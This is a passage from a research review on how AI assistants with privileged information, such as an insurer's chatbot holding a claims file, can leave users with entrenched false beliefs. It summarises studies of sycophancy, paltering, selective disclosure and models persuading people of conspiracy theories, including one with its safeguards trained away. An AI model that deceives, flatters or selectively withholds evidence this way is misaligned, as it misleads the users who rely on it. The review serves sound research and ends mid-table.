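# Whether AI systems with privileged information can entrench false beliefs in users

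## What the AI knows that the user does not, and when a false belief counts as entrenched

Information asymmetry between an AI system and its user means that the system knows something relevant that the user does not. It arises in most uses of chatbots, since people tend to ask about things they do not already know. Researchers study it because the system could leave its user with a false belief, on purpose or by mistake, and the user might have no way of finding out. The question matters more in practice now that chatbots are a common way to look things up. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026, and about four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information. That share is of all adults, including the half who never use a chatbot.

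### An assistant with the whole file

A pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen and ruins the floor. She asks the AI assistant on her home insurer's website whether her policy will pay. The assistant has read the whole policy and the claims file, but she sees only the chat. In a note in the file, the insurer's assessor attributes the damage to a sudden burst, which the policy covers, and mentions some old, unrelated stains under the boards.

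Similar services already exist. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the insurer Travelers had launched a voice assistant that handles claim calls, starting with car damage, gives callers information about their policy, and can "help customers make an informed decision about filing a claim".

The assistant in the kitchen case may have four advantages over the customer, and she can do more about some than others.

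The clearest advantage is evidence that only the assistant can see. The assessor's note is privileged information, meaning evidence or instructions that the AI system has and the user cannot see or easily obtain. The policy itself is a borderline case, because she probably has a copy. A search engine, second chatbot or neighbour cannot tell her what the assessor wrote, so checking elsewhere does not help unless the insurer releases the file. Few experiments build in this advantage. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does so with a simulated shop in which the assistant has all or part of the table of each product's features, while the shopper can directly observe only the price.

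The assistant also has wider general knowledge, because it can draw on a great deal of text about how insurers word exclusions and how claims usually run. Users can check this kind of information elsewhere, though it takes time. According to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, customers already use generative AI tools to compare coverage and clarify policy terms before they contact an insurer. However, a user can look up every fact and still be unable to judge the answer as a whole. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people rating code written by a model when they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

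A hidden goal is an aim that the system was given or acquired in training and that nobody has told the user about. The insurer might have instructed the assistant to keep payouts low. The customer cannot look this up, although she may guess it from the insurer's interests. She can still check any public facts the assistant cites. When Liang and colleagues prompted assistants to serve both the user and an institution with commercial interests, claims made without evidence rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

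Training can produce a similar aim without anyone writing it down. In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3-8b data showing that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted. In 11.8% of cases, the model claimed that the product had it. After further training on human feedback, which rewarded immediate user satisfaction, the model did so in 67.9% of cases. Llama-3-8b is an old model, so these percentages should not be applied to current systems, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's age.

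Finally, the assistant may know things about the customer. If she has written that she suspects the pipe was too old to qualify, it can pick out facts that fit the suspicion. She can partly get around this by asking again in neutral words from a new account, or by asking a source that has no information about her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports, from theory and experiment, that information chosen to fit people's hypotheses made them more confident but no closer to the truth. The practical importance of this effect is contested. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) accepts that earlier work on confirmation bias gives reason to worry about sycophancy (a system's tendency to agree with the user's stated view), but concludes that its own evidence should ease the worry.

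Results for one kind of advantage do not necessarily apply to another. Most experiments test a system that knows more than its user or has a hidden goal. A participant in such a study who could have caught the falsehood with a quick search is in a different position from the customer with the kitchen floor.

### Four ways to the same false belief

Suppose the customer leaves the chat wrongly believing that her policy will not pay. She could have come to believe this in several ways. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish three forms of deception in negotiation: lying by commission, the active use of false statements; lying by omission, the passive failure to disclose relevant information; and paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. An AI system can also cause a false belief through honest error.

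| Route | What the assistant does | Are its statements true? | Does it have the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Tells her that the policy does not cover floors | No | Yes |
| Paltering | Tells her that the policy excludes slow leaks and that the assessor found old stains under the boards | Yes | Yes |
| Silence | She remarks that old pipes are surely excluded, and it moves on to her contact details | It makes none on the point | Yes |
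| Honest error | Misreads the exclusion for slow leaks and tells her that it applies | No | No |

In all four cases she may decide not to claim, and she loses the same money.

Silence is the weakest of these tools, because it works only on a customer who already holds the mistaken belief or fails to ask. Rogers and colleagues describe an experiment by Schweitzer and Croson on the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who asked no direct question never learned of the fault. Paltering works through selective disclosure, or choosing which true facts to tell and which to withhold, so an adviser can use it to mislead even a customer who asks questions and checks each sentence of the reply.

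From the customer's side a lie and an honest error can consist of the same words. Telling them apart requires some estimate of what the system itself treats as true. Liang and colleagues obtain one by putting a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability *p* that it assigns to "true". They then record whether the model asserts the statement to a user (*y* = 1) or denies it (*y* = 0), and compute the correlation *r* between *p* and *y* over many statements. Their index of indifference to truth is

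BI = 1 − |*r*|.

If *r* is close to +1, the model asserts what it rates as probable, and any falsehoods it tells are honest errors. If *r* is close to −1, it systematically asserts the opposite, which is lying. In both cases the index is near 0. An index near 1 means the model's claims have little to do with its own estimates. The index does not detect paltering, since a palterer asserts only things it rates as true. To detect paltering, an evaluator has to compare the impression left on the user with the evidence the system had.

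Some definitions cover only deliberate deception. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines deception as a model's capability to "deliberately and strategically misinform a user". That is sensible to measure if the concern is scheming systems, but it leaves out an assistant that misinforms a user by mistake, like the one that misread the exclusion.

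### Three tests of entrenchment

An entrenched belief is a false belief that persists through time, the user's own checks and an explicit correction. An evaluator can test each of these. To see whether the belief lasts, the evaluator asks the customer again some weeks later whether the policy pays for the floor. To see whether it survives her own checks, the evaluator lets her do whatever she ordinarily would, such as rereading the policy or asking a friend, and then asks her. To see whether it survives correction, someone tells her plainly that the assessor found a sudden burst and that the policy covers it, and the evaluator records whether she changes her mind and whether the change lasts. Each test needs a comparison with similar customers who never had the misleading chat, because some customers would get the answer wrong without it.

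A belief may last for months because nobody checks it, then give way at the first correction, so it can pass one test of entrenchment and fail another. How long such a belief lasts depends partly on how often people check. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, a summary of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, puts the share who regularly click through to original sources at 4%. That figure concerns news, and people may well check more carefully when the question is about a ruined floor.

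Correcting a false belief also depends on someone who has the evidence and is willing to share it. In the insurance case, only the insurer has the assessor's note. A belief that an experimenter could correct in five minutes might survive for years outside the laboratory because the only party with the evidence has no reason to share it.

A shift in belief measured just after a chat passes none of the three tests, because no time has passed, the participant has had no real chance to look anything up, and nobody has contradicted the AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. The model had a hidden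 goal and, in most versions, permission to lie, but participants could have found any evidence it had for themselves. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the chat. This apparently firm belief fell to 10 after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. Because the researchers corrected misled participants straight away, their results cannot show how long such a belief would have lasted without correction.

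### Discernment and truth advantage

Measuring belief in a single false claim is incomplete, because a chat can also change how much people believe true claims. Suppose an evaluator shows customers five true and five false statements about their policy and asks how much they believe each, from 0 to 100. Before the chat, they rate the true statements 60 on average and the false ones 40. Their discernment, the difference between the two averages, is 20 points. After the chat, the averages are 70 and 60, so discernment has halved to 10 points even though the customers believe the true statements more.

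General suspicion can also be mistaken for better discernment. If the chat had only made users suspicious of everything, with averages of 45 for true statements and 25 for false ones, belief in the false statements would have fallen by 15 points, but discernment would still be 20.

People's beliefs and what they share can also change separately. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a three-country experiment that compared a chatbot and two other treatments, Static and Links, with a control group. All three treatments reduced people's willingness to share false claims by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. Only the chatbot produced a statistically significant gain in discernment, and it was small, at 0.097 standard deviations. An evaluator who measured only sharing would have judged the three treatments about equally effective.

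Truth advantage is how much further a persuader moves people when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. Suppose two groups of customers both start at 50 on whether the policy pays. The assistant truthfully argues to one group that it does, and their belief in that claim rises to 64. It argues to the other group that the policy does not pay, and their belief in this false claim rises to 62. The truth advantage is 14 − 12 = 2 points. Although this is positive, the second group's belief in the false claim has still risen by 12 points, so a truth advantage offers little protection to someone who hears only the false side.

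Costello and colleagues estimate truth advantage by comparing the model's success in arguing against conspiracy theories with its success in arguing for them. This assumes the theories are false. An automated fact-check classed 91% of them as false and 2% as true, so the assumption is reasonable for the group as a whole.

### Why an answer given at a moment of doubt might stick

In June 2023, the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made an early argument in *Science* for expecting entrenchment. They were mainly concerned with bias and fabrication in ordinary use, without a malicious party, so the problem they describe is closest to honest error.

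The argument starts from the premise that people, from early childhood, form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when the source seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers show uncertainty by pausing, correcting themselves or saying "I think", whereas the chatbots of the time produced fluent, confident text whether or not it was right. Repeated exposure to a false statement also strengthens belief in it, even when it contradicts what the person already knew.

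The most distinctive step in the argument is that people ask chatbots questions when they are uncertain, which is also when they are most open to changing their minds. Even a wrong answer resolves the uncertainty. The person then becomes less curious and no longer weighs later evidence as she would have while making up her mind. Kidd and Birhane concluded that a false belief acquired this way would be hard to correct, and that chatbots could distort beliefs more than search engines do.

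The psychological evidence for each step comes largely from studies of people learning without chatbots, so the conclusion is best treated as a hypothesis. Some later findings fit it. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. However, this held for both true and false conclusions, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

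The comparison with search has less support so far. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people learned about debated topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and similar proportions of each group strengthened, weakened or reversed their attitudes. Among the chatbot users, 66.3% did not change their attitude at all. The study is a weak test, since it had fewer than 200 participants, the chatbot users sent about three prompts each, and it measured attitudes on open questions instead of belief in a planted falsehood. The evidence against the prediction that corrections will fail is stronger, because corrections have worked in experiments, though typically when they came within minutes of the false claim and from someone who knew exactly what needed correcting.

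## Modelling how a selective adviser misleads a careful user

In theory, an adviser who can only choose which true facts to show should find it hard to mislead anyone. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers showing that, under certain conditions, a party who knows more than its audience ends up revealing everything, including the facts that count against it. Economists call this result unravelling.

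Suppose a city gives equal numbers of restaurants an A, B, C or D for hygiene, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to a diner. Each restaurant may post its grade or leave its window blank. If all the windows are blank, diners assume the average of 2.5, so restaurants with an A gain by posting. A blank window then means a B, C or D, worth 2 points on average, so restaurants with a B gain by posting too. That lowers the value of a blank window to 1.5, so restaurants with a C also post. Only restaurants with a D still leave their windows blank, so diners can infer that a blank window means a D.

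The customer with the ruined kitchen floor could reason the same way. If the insurer's assistant wanted to avoid a payout and showed her only two lines of the assessor's report, she would conclude that the other lines supported her claim.

### What unravelling requires

This reasoning works only if the customer knows what evidence the adviser holds. Diners can interpret a missing grade because they know every restaurant has one, but the customer does not know that the claims file contains an assessor's note, so she can infer nothing from the assistant's silence about it. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) told participants in their experiment how many pieces of evidence the adviser had, but acknowledge that in many real settings only the adviser knows this number.

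She must also be able to verify what the adviser shows her. An AI system can misquote a document or invent one, and she cannot open the claims file to compare. A link to the original passage would let her check the facts the assistant mentions, but would not reveal those it leaves out.

Finally, the user must treat missing facts as evidence against the side the adviser favours, so she has to notice that facts are missing and know which side that is. A chatbot's answer may contain so many true and relevant facts that she doesn't notice the omission. If the system has a hidden goal, she cannot tell whether the missing facts would support her claim or undermine it.

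The theory also assumes that the adviser has room to show everything. An assistant that has read a 200-page file must leave most of it out of a short reply, so an omission can have an innocent explanation. Farina and colleagues designed their experiment around this limit on space.

### How people read what an adviser leaves out

People tend to trust silence too much, even when they know the other side has something to reveal. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game between an informed sender and an uninformed receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they withheld. On average, the senders predicted the receivers' reactions correctly, so they had good reason to expect that they would gain by withholding information.

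Jin and colleagues add that receivers made this mistake "in the absence of repeated feedback". Chatbot users usually lack such feedback too, since nobody tells them afterwards what the system knew and left out.

Farina and colleagues gave receivers more help. In each round, only the sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, along with some balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn 45% of the balls were marked A, against 10% in the yellow urn. The sender chose which balls to show, and the receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, while senders earned more for high ones whatever the colour, and receivers knew this.

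The researchers let senders show at most one ball or at most three. Each sender had either just as many balls as they could show, 10 balls, or 50. Both players knew these numbers, and after every round both saw the colour of the urn and all of the sender's balls. The 414 participants, students at two New York universities, each played 30 rounds, and the main results come from the last 15.

When senders had no spare balls, they showed only about two-thirds of the balls they could have shown. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the places, mostly with the best letters available, so receivers saw almost no gaps to make them suspicious. A chatbot with a long file is in a similar position, because it can give a full answer and still leave out everything unfavourable.

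Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more choice, but not sceptical enough. When a sender had only one ball and showed an A, the average estimate for red was 82%. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, it was still 64%. A sender with 50 balls from the yellow urn has at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender had shown their best ball, an A would have been almost uninformative and the right estimate would have been about 50%.

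Some senders were more honest than that, so an estimate a little above 50% was reasonable. Farina and colleagues therefore worked out how an ideal receiver would have responded to the senders' actual behaviour. For messages of equal quality, an ideal receiver would have lowered the estimate by about 26 points when the number of available balls rose from one to 50, but actual receivers lowered it by 17. Where senders could show three balls, an ideal receiver would have lowered it by 43 points, and actual receivers lowered it by 28.

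In the version with three places and 50 balls, 17% of senders were honest, regularly holding back misleading good letters when the urn was yellow. They earned less as a result, averaging about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who behaved as the theory predicts. Because of them, the messages carried more information than the theory predicted. An AI adviser might show the same restraint if its developers trained it to, but training that rewarded only persuasion would be unlikely to produce it.

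People may also fail to connect what an adviser reveals on one subject with its silence on another. In a laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* compared senders who could disclose one attribute with senders who could disclose two. Senders with two attributes revealed more unfavourable information because they expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

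All the advisers in these experiments were people. The results still suggest that the customer in the kitchen case would be too trusting, because she has less information than Farina and colleagues' receivers had. She does not know how many facts the assistant holds, and she never sees the whole file.

### Changing a decision without hiding anything

An adviser can influence even someone who reasons perfectly and sees everything the adviser finds. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. By law he must report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

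Before the investigation, the judge thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. She wants to reach the just verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no further evidence, she always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants.

The prosecutor does better with a test that is only partly revealing. The test always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence otherwise. Out of 100 defendants, the test points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 70 × 3/7 = 30 who are innocent. When the judge sees this result, she puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, or one half, which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent.

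Her beliefs remain right on average. After a result pointing to guilt, which happens 60% of the time, she believes in guilt with probability 0.5. After any other result, she is certain of innocence. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same probability she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit that Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, places on the beliefs a sender can produce. The sender can gain whenever the receiver would not do what he wants without his influence and a slight change in her belief would not change her decision.

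The judge gets no benefit from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With the prosecutor's test she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, and acquits the other 40, so she is again right in 70 cases out of 100.

An AI system that decides which searches to run before it answers has some of the prosecutor's power. It could report everything it found and still influence the decision through what it looked for. However, the judge in the model knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, whereas a chatbot user often does not know what the system chose not to look for. The judge also never becomes confident of a falsehood, since her belief in guilt goes no higher than 50%. Bayesian persuasion therefore explains how an adviser can change decisions, but not how careful users become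 very confident of something false, which requires them to be wrong about how the adviser selects evidence.

### Two facts per round

A made-up example shows how much this depends on what the user knows. Its figures are simple arithmetic and come from no study.

The customer starts out 50% confident that her policy pays, and it does. Each fact in the file favours "it pays" with probability 3/5. If the policy did not pay, that probability would be 2/5. In every round the assistant sees two new facts and shows her one. Its goal is to convince her that the policy does not pay, so it shows her an unfavourable fact whenever it has one. Both facts favour "it pays" in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds, so she sees an unfavourable fact in the other 64%.

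Suppose the assistant reports only true facts and she thinks it picks them at random. She then takes an unfavourable fact to be 1.5 times as likely if the policy does not pay as if it does, so each one multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. Each favourable fact divides them by 1.5. To be 99% sure of the falsehood she needs odds of 99 to 1, which requires log 99 ÷ log 1.5 = 11.3 more unfavourable facts than favourable ones. This lead grows by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 facts per round on average, so she reaches 99% in about 41 rounds.

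If she knows the assistant's rule, she can work out that it would show an unfavourable fact in 84% of rounds if the policy did not pay, and in 64% if it did. Each unfavourable fact therefore multiplies her odds on the falsehood by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3. A favourable fact is strong evidence, because the assistant shows one only when it has nothing else, and it divides those odds by 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. Her belief drifts towards the truth, and on average she is 99% sure that the policy pays after about 39 rounds.

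| How the assistant picks | What the user assumes | What she comes to believe | Average rounds to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable fact whenever possible | A random choice | The falsehood | About 41 |
| Unfavourable fact whenever possible | The assistant's actual rule | The truth | About 39 |
| At random | A random choice | The truth | About 57 |

The assistant behaves identically in the first two rows, so the harm comes entirely from the user's mistake about how it selects facts. A user who knows the rule learns faster from the biased assistant than from a random one, because she can infer something about the fact she doesn't see from each fact she does. Farina and colleagues found a similar effect for senders who could show three balls. Increasing their supply from three balls to 10 made their messages more informative, but a supply of 50 made them much less informative.

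The customer is unlikely to know the rule exactly, but she might suspect that the assistant is biased.

### A chatbot that chooses facts to agree with its user

Unlike the assistant in the two-fact example, which always argues for the same side, a sycophantic chatbot argues for whichever side the user seems to favour. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled such a chatbot to study cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations. They cite the Human Line Project, which had documented almost 300 such cases.

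In the model, the user is unsure which of two possibilities is true, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws some data points that bear on the question, such as the day's news reports about vaccines. It does not know the true answer.
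3. The chatbot reports one data point. With probability π it picks the report that will do most to strengthen the opinion that she has just stated. Otherwise it chooses a data point at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues varied the chatbot's degree of sycophancy, π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. As in the two-fact example, each round had two data points, each favouring the truth with probability 3/5, and the user started at 50% confidence. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood.

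The model includes two kinds of chatbot and two kinds of user. When sycophantic, an inventing chatbot may make up a data point, while a fact-bound chatbot may only choose among true ones. A naive user believes that the chatbot always picks data points at random and reports them truthfully. An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of this rate, π, as equally likely and revises her estimate as the replies come in.

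| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing chatbot | Spirals rise from almost none at π = 0 to half of all conversations at π = 1, and are already significantly more frequent at 0.1 | Far fewer spirals, but significantly more than at π = 0 for values from 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 upwards |
| Fact-bound chatbot | Fewer spirals than with the inventing chatbot, but significantly more than at π = 0 from 0.1 upwards | Fewer than for naive users, but significantly more than at π = 0 from 0.2 upwards |

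Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up data at random, regardless of what the user said, to separate the effects of sycophancy and invention. Naive users sometimes spiralled with this chatbot, but at every value of π above 0 they did so less often than with the sycophantic chatbot that made up data. In the model, agreeing with the user therefore adds a danger beyond that of false information.

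The fact-bound chatbot harmed informed users more than the inventing one did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect in selected true facts than in invented ones. An inventing chatbot with a high π agrees with the user every time, so she soon stops trusting it. A fact-bound chatbot sometimes has no fact that supports her opinion and must report one against it, which makes it look more independent than it is.

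A further calculation from the model's numbers shows why restricting a chatbot to facts slows the spiral for naive users but does not prevent it. If the fact-bound chatbot is always sycophantic (π = 1), it can find a supporting fact in 64% of rounds when the user states the falsehood and 84% when she states the truth. On average, its replies therefore move her towards the truth until her confidence in the falsehood passes about 71%, and towards the falsehood above that point. For the inventing chatbot, which can always supply support, the tipping point is 50%. If only half of the replies are sycophantic, the tipping points rise to about 92% for the fact-bound chatbot and 60% for the inventing one.

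A chatbot that sticks to facts is thus most dangerous to someone who is already fairly sure of a falsehood, although a run of bad luck can push a less certain user past the tipping point. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which a user's opinion can settle into either an objective or a delusional state, and a taste for flattery is one of the factors that influence which.

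An informed user has a correct model of the chatbot, except that she doesn't know π, and she starts with even odds. Bayes' rule then implies that she can become 99% sure of something false in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over all the values of π that she thought equally likely. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the remaining increases are small, but argue that small risks matter for a product with very many users. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

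In the model, therefore, warning users that a chatbot may be sycophantic helps a great deal, though less than telling them its exact selection rule would. This may not hold for real users, since few people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### What the simulation leaves open

The simulation shows that the mechanism can work even when the user reasons well. It cannot show how often real people form false beliefs this way. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible parameters and did not fit them to conversations. They report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern across conditions.

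The user in the model learns about the world only from the chatbot. She cannot read a newspaper, ask a doctor or stop the conversation. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but this limit applies only to people who have no other source of information. An ordinary person who calls the insurer may do better than an ideal reasoner who relies on the chatbot alone. The model also includes no outside correction, so it cannot show whether a belief that reached 99% confidence would survive one.

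The sycophancy rate of real systems is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports from the same work that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure exactly measures π, the chance that a chatbot selects its evidence to please the user. The rate also varies between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called SpiralBench, ChatGPT-5 was much less sycophantic than the earlier GPT-4o and more willing to push back. Newer systems have since been released, so the 2025 estimate may not apply to current ones.

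Records of real conversations offer some support for the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people who had developed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. About 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. This is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' account, but the better fit does not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. The logs also cannot show how common the problem is, because they come only from people who became deluded.

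### An experiment on discovering a rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by the psychologists Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, tests a closely related theory on people. In the theory, a user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells it to a chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example that fits her hypothesis, and she treats the example as a fresh sample from the world.

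The consequences differ for users as a group and for each user alone. Let *p*(*h* | *d*₀) be the probability that users give to a hypothesis *h* after the initial evidence *d*₀. The chatbot's example, *d*₁, comes from whichever hypothesis the user happened to state, and users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. The examples as a whole are therefore just what users already expected to see, and the average belief does not move:

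average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Each user keeps receiving examples that fit her own hypothesis and becomes more confident in it, but users as a group learn nothing from the conversation. Random samples from the world would gradually have led them to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They told 557 online participants that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers and gave 2-4-6 as an example. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Many people would guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another example from GPT-5.1-Chat. Participants could not look up the rule, so it was privileged information.

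The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for five groups. For the first group, it chose examples that fitted both the participant's hypothesis and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by two". For the second, it chose examples that broke the hypothesis but obeyed the rule, such as 2-8-14. For the third, it gave random sets of even numbers. For the fourth, the researchers told it to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about examples. For the fifth, it followed its default behaviour.

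| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that broke the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Enthusiastic agreement | 11.8% | (no figure in the main comparisons) |
| Examples that fitted the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants with the default chatbot were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as those who saw random examples, yet they became more confident. The default chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot instructed to confirm hypotheses. It had no instructions to mislead anyone, so a user could meet the same problem even if the company offering the service had no hidden goal. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the default chatbot may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples, or that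 its training on human ratings had rewarded agreement.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than some of the evidence on discovery. Discovery rates did not differ to a statistically significant degree between participants shown examples that fitted their hypothesis (8.4%) and those shown examples that broke it (14.1%). But even among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with fitting examples and fell by 15.8 with hypothesis-breaking ones. Random examples helped mainly by showing people that they were wrong, since about 70% of that group still failed to find the rule. More people dropped out of that group than out of the others, but too few to explain a fivefold difference.

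This experiment is a better test of selected truths than the simulation, because real people responded to accurate examples from a widely used model. But the task was an abstract puzzle that took most participants about five minutes. They had no strong prior beliefs and nothing at stake, and nobody checked later whether they still believed the wrong rule. An experiment on claims that people care about, or one that let them consult other sources, could give a different result.

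### Whether language models disclose strategically

The default chatbot in the puzzle did harm without necessarily planning what to reveal. A more capable system might choose its disclosures deliberately, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does. Cheng and You's *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of this by having one model try to persuade another on controversial topics. The second model stated its position on a seven-point scale before and after.

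Larger sending models were generally more persuasive. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive, moved the receiver by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 over three rounds. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B moved it by 0.04 and 0.42 points. Cheng and You also trained a small model by rewarding it for successful persuasion, which raised its average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

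These gains show that the models could persuade, but not how they selected information. To study that, Cheng and You measured how similar in meaning a model's successive messages were. Larger models' messages became less similar as the exchange went on, which Cheng and You interpret as a sign that those models adapt what they disclose, as theory predicts a strategic sender would.

That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. A model's messages could differ because it was trying new arguments, even if it never withheld any information. The theory is about choosing which facts to share when the receiver lacks them, and a sender has few such facts in a public controversy.

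The receivers were also language models, and their susceptibility varied widely. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. Cheng and You had 45 people review transcripts and found that the receiver's changes of position mostly looked reasonable, but these reviewers were not themselves the targets of persuasion. A more direct test would give the sending model a fixed file of facts and compare which ones it shows to a receiver who knows what the file contains and to one who does not.

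## Measuring how far lies and selected truths move beliefs

To measure how far an AI system shifts people's beliefs, an evaluator has to ask them what they believe before and after a conversation, and then rule out other explanations for the change. Costello and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories, using a procedure that other evaluators could copy for most false claims.

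### What each step of the measurement guards against

A model summarized each participant's theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. The first rating, taken before the chat, ensures that people who already believed the theory are not counted as persuaded. The researchers kept only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95, so a sample of firm believers would make the model look much better at arguing against theories than for them.

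The researchers then randomly assigned the model a side to argue. Comparing believers who heard one side with sceptics who heard the other could have confused differences between the two groups with differences between the effects of true and false arguments.

These studies had no control group that talked with the model about an unrelated subject. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier experiments, in which people who had such conversations barely changed their beliefs. The assumption that the same would hold here matters most for the truth advantage. Suppose that just answering the question twice raised everyone's rating by 2 points. The gain from arguing for a theory would look 2 points too large and the drop from arguing against it 2 points too small, so the truth advantage would come out 4 points too low. The difference between the two groups' final ratings would not change.

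The evaluator also has to check that the model tried to persuade people. If a model refuses to argue for a falsehood and the evaluator counts the refusal as failed persuasion, people will seem to have resisted an argument they never received. Costello and colleagues had another model judge from the first substantive reply whether the persuading model was arguing for its assigned side. Its judgements matched those of human coders 84% of the time, about as often as human coders agree with each other.

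Discarding the refusals could skew the comparison, because a model might refuse mainly when a theory is absurd, which would leave the more plausible theories on the false side. In three of their four studies, the researchers therefore also estimated whether the model would have obeyed the opposite instruction in each conversation, and ran another comparison using only the conversations that passed both checks.

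Finally, fact-checking helps separate lies from selected truths. Software split the model's replies into claims, and a search-enabled Perplexity model scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false. Like Liang and colleagues' index, this method misses paltering. It also works only when the evidence is public, so in the kitchen case the evaluator would need the claims file.

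### Arguing for and against the same kind of theory

In Study 1, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with extra training to remove its safeguards. In Study 2, they used the standard version. They allowed both versions to invent evidence. In Study 3, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Persuader | Participants | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
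|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
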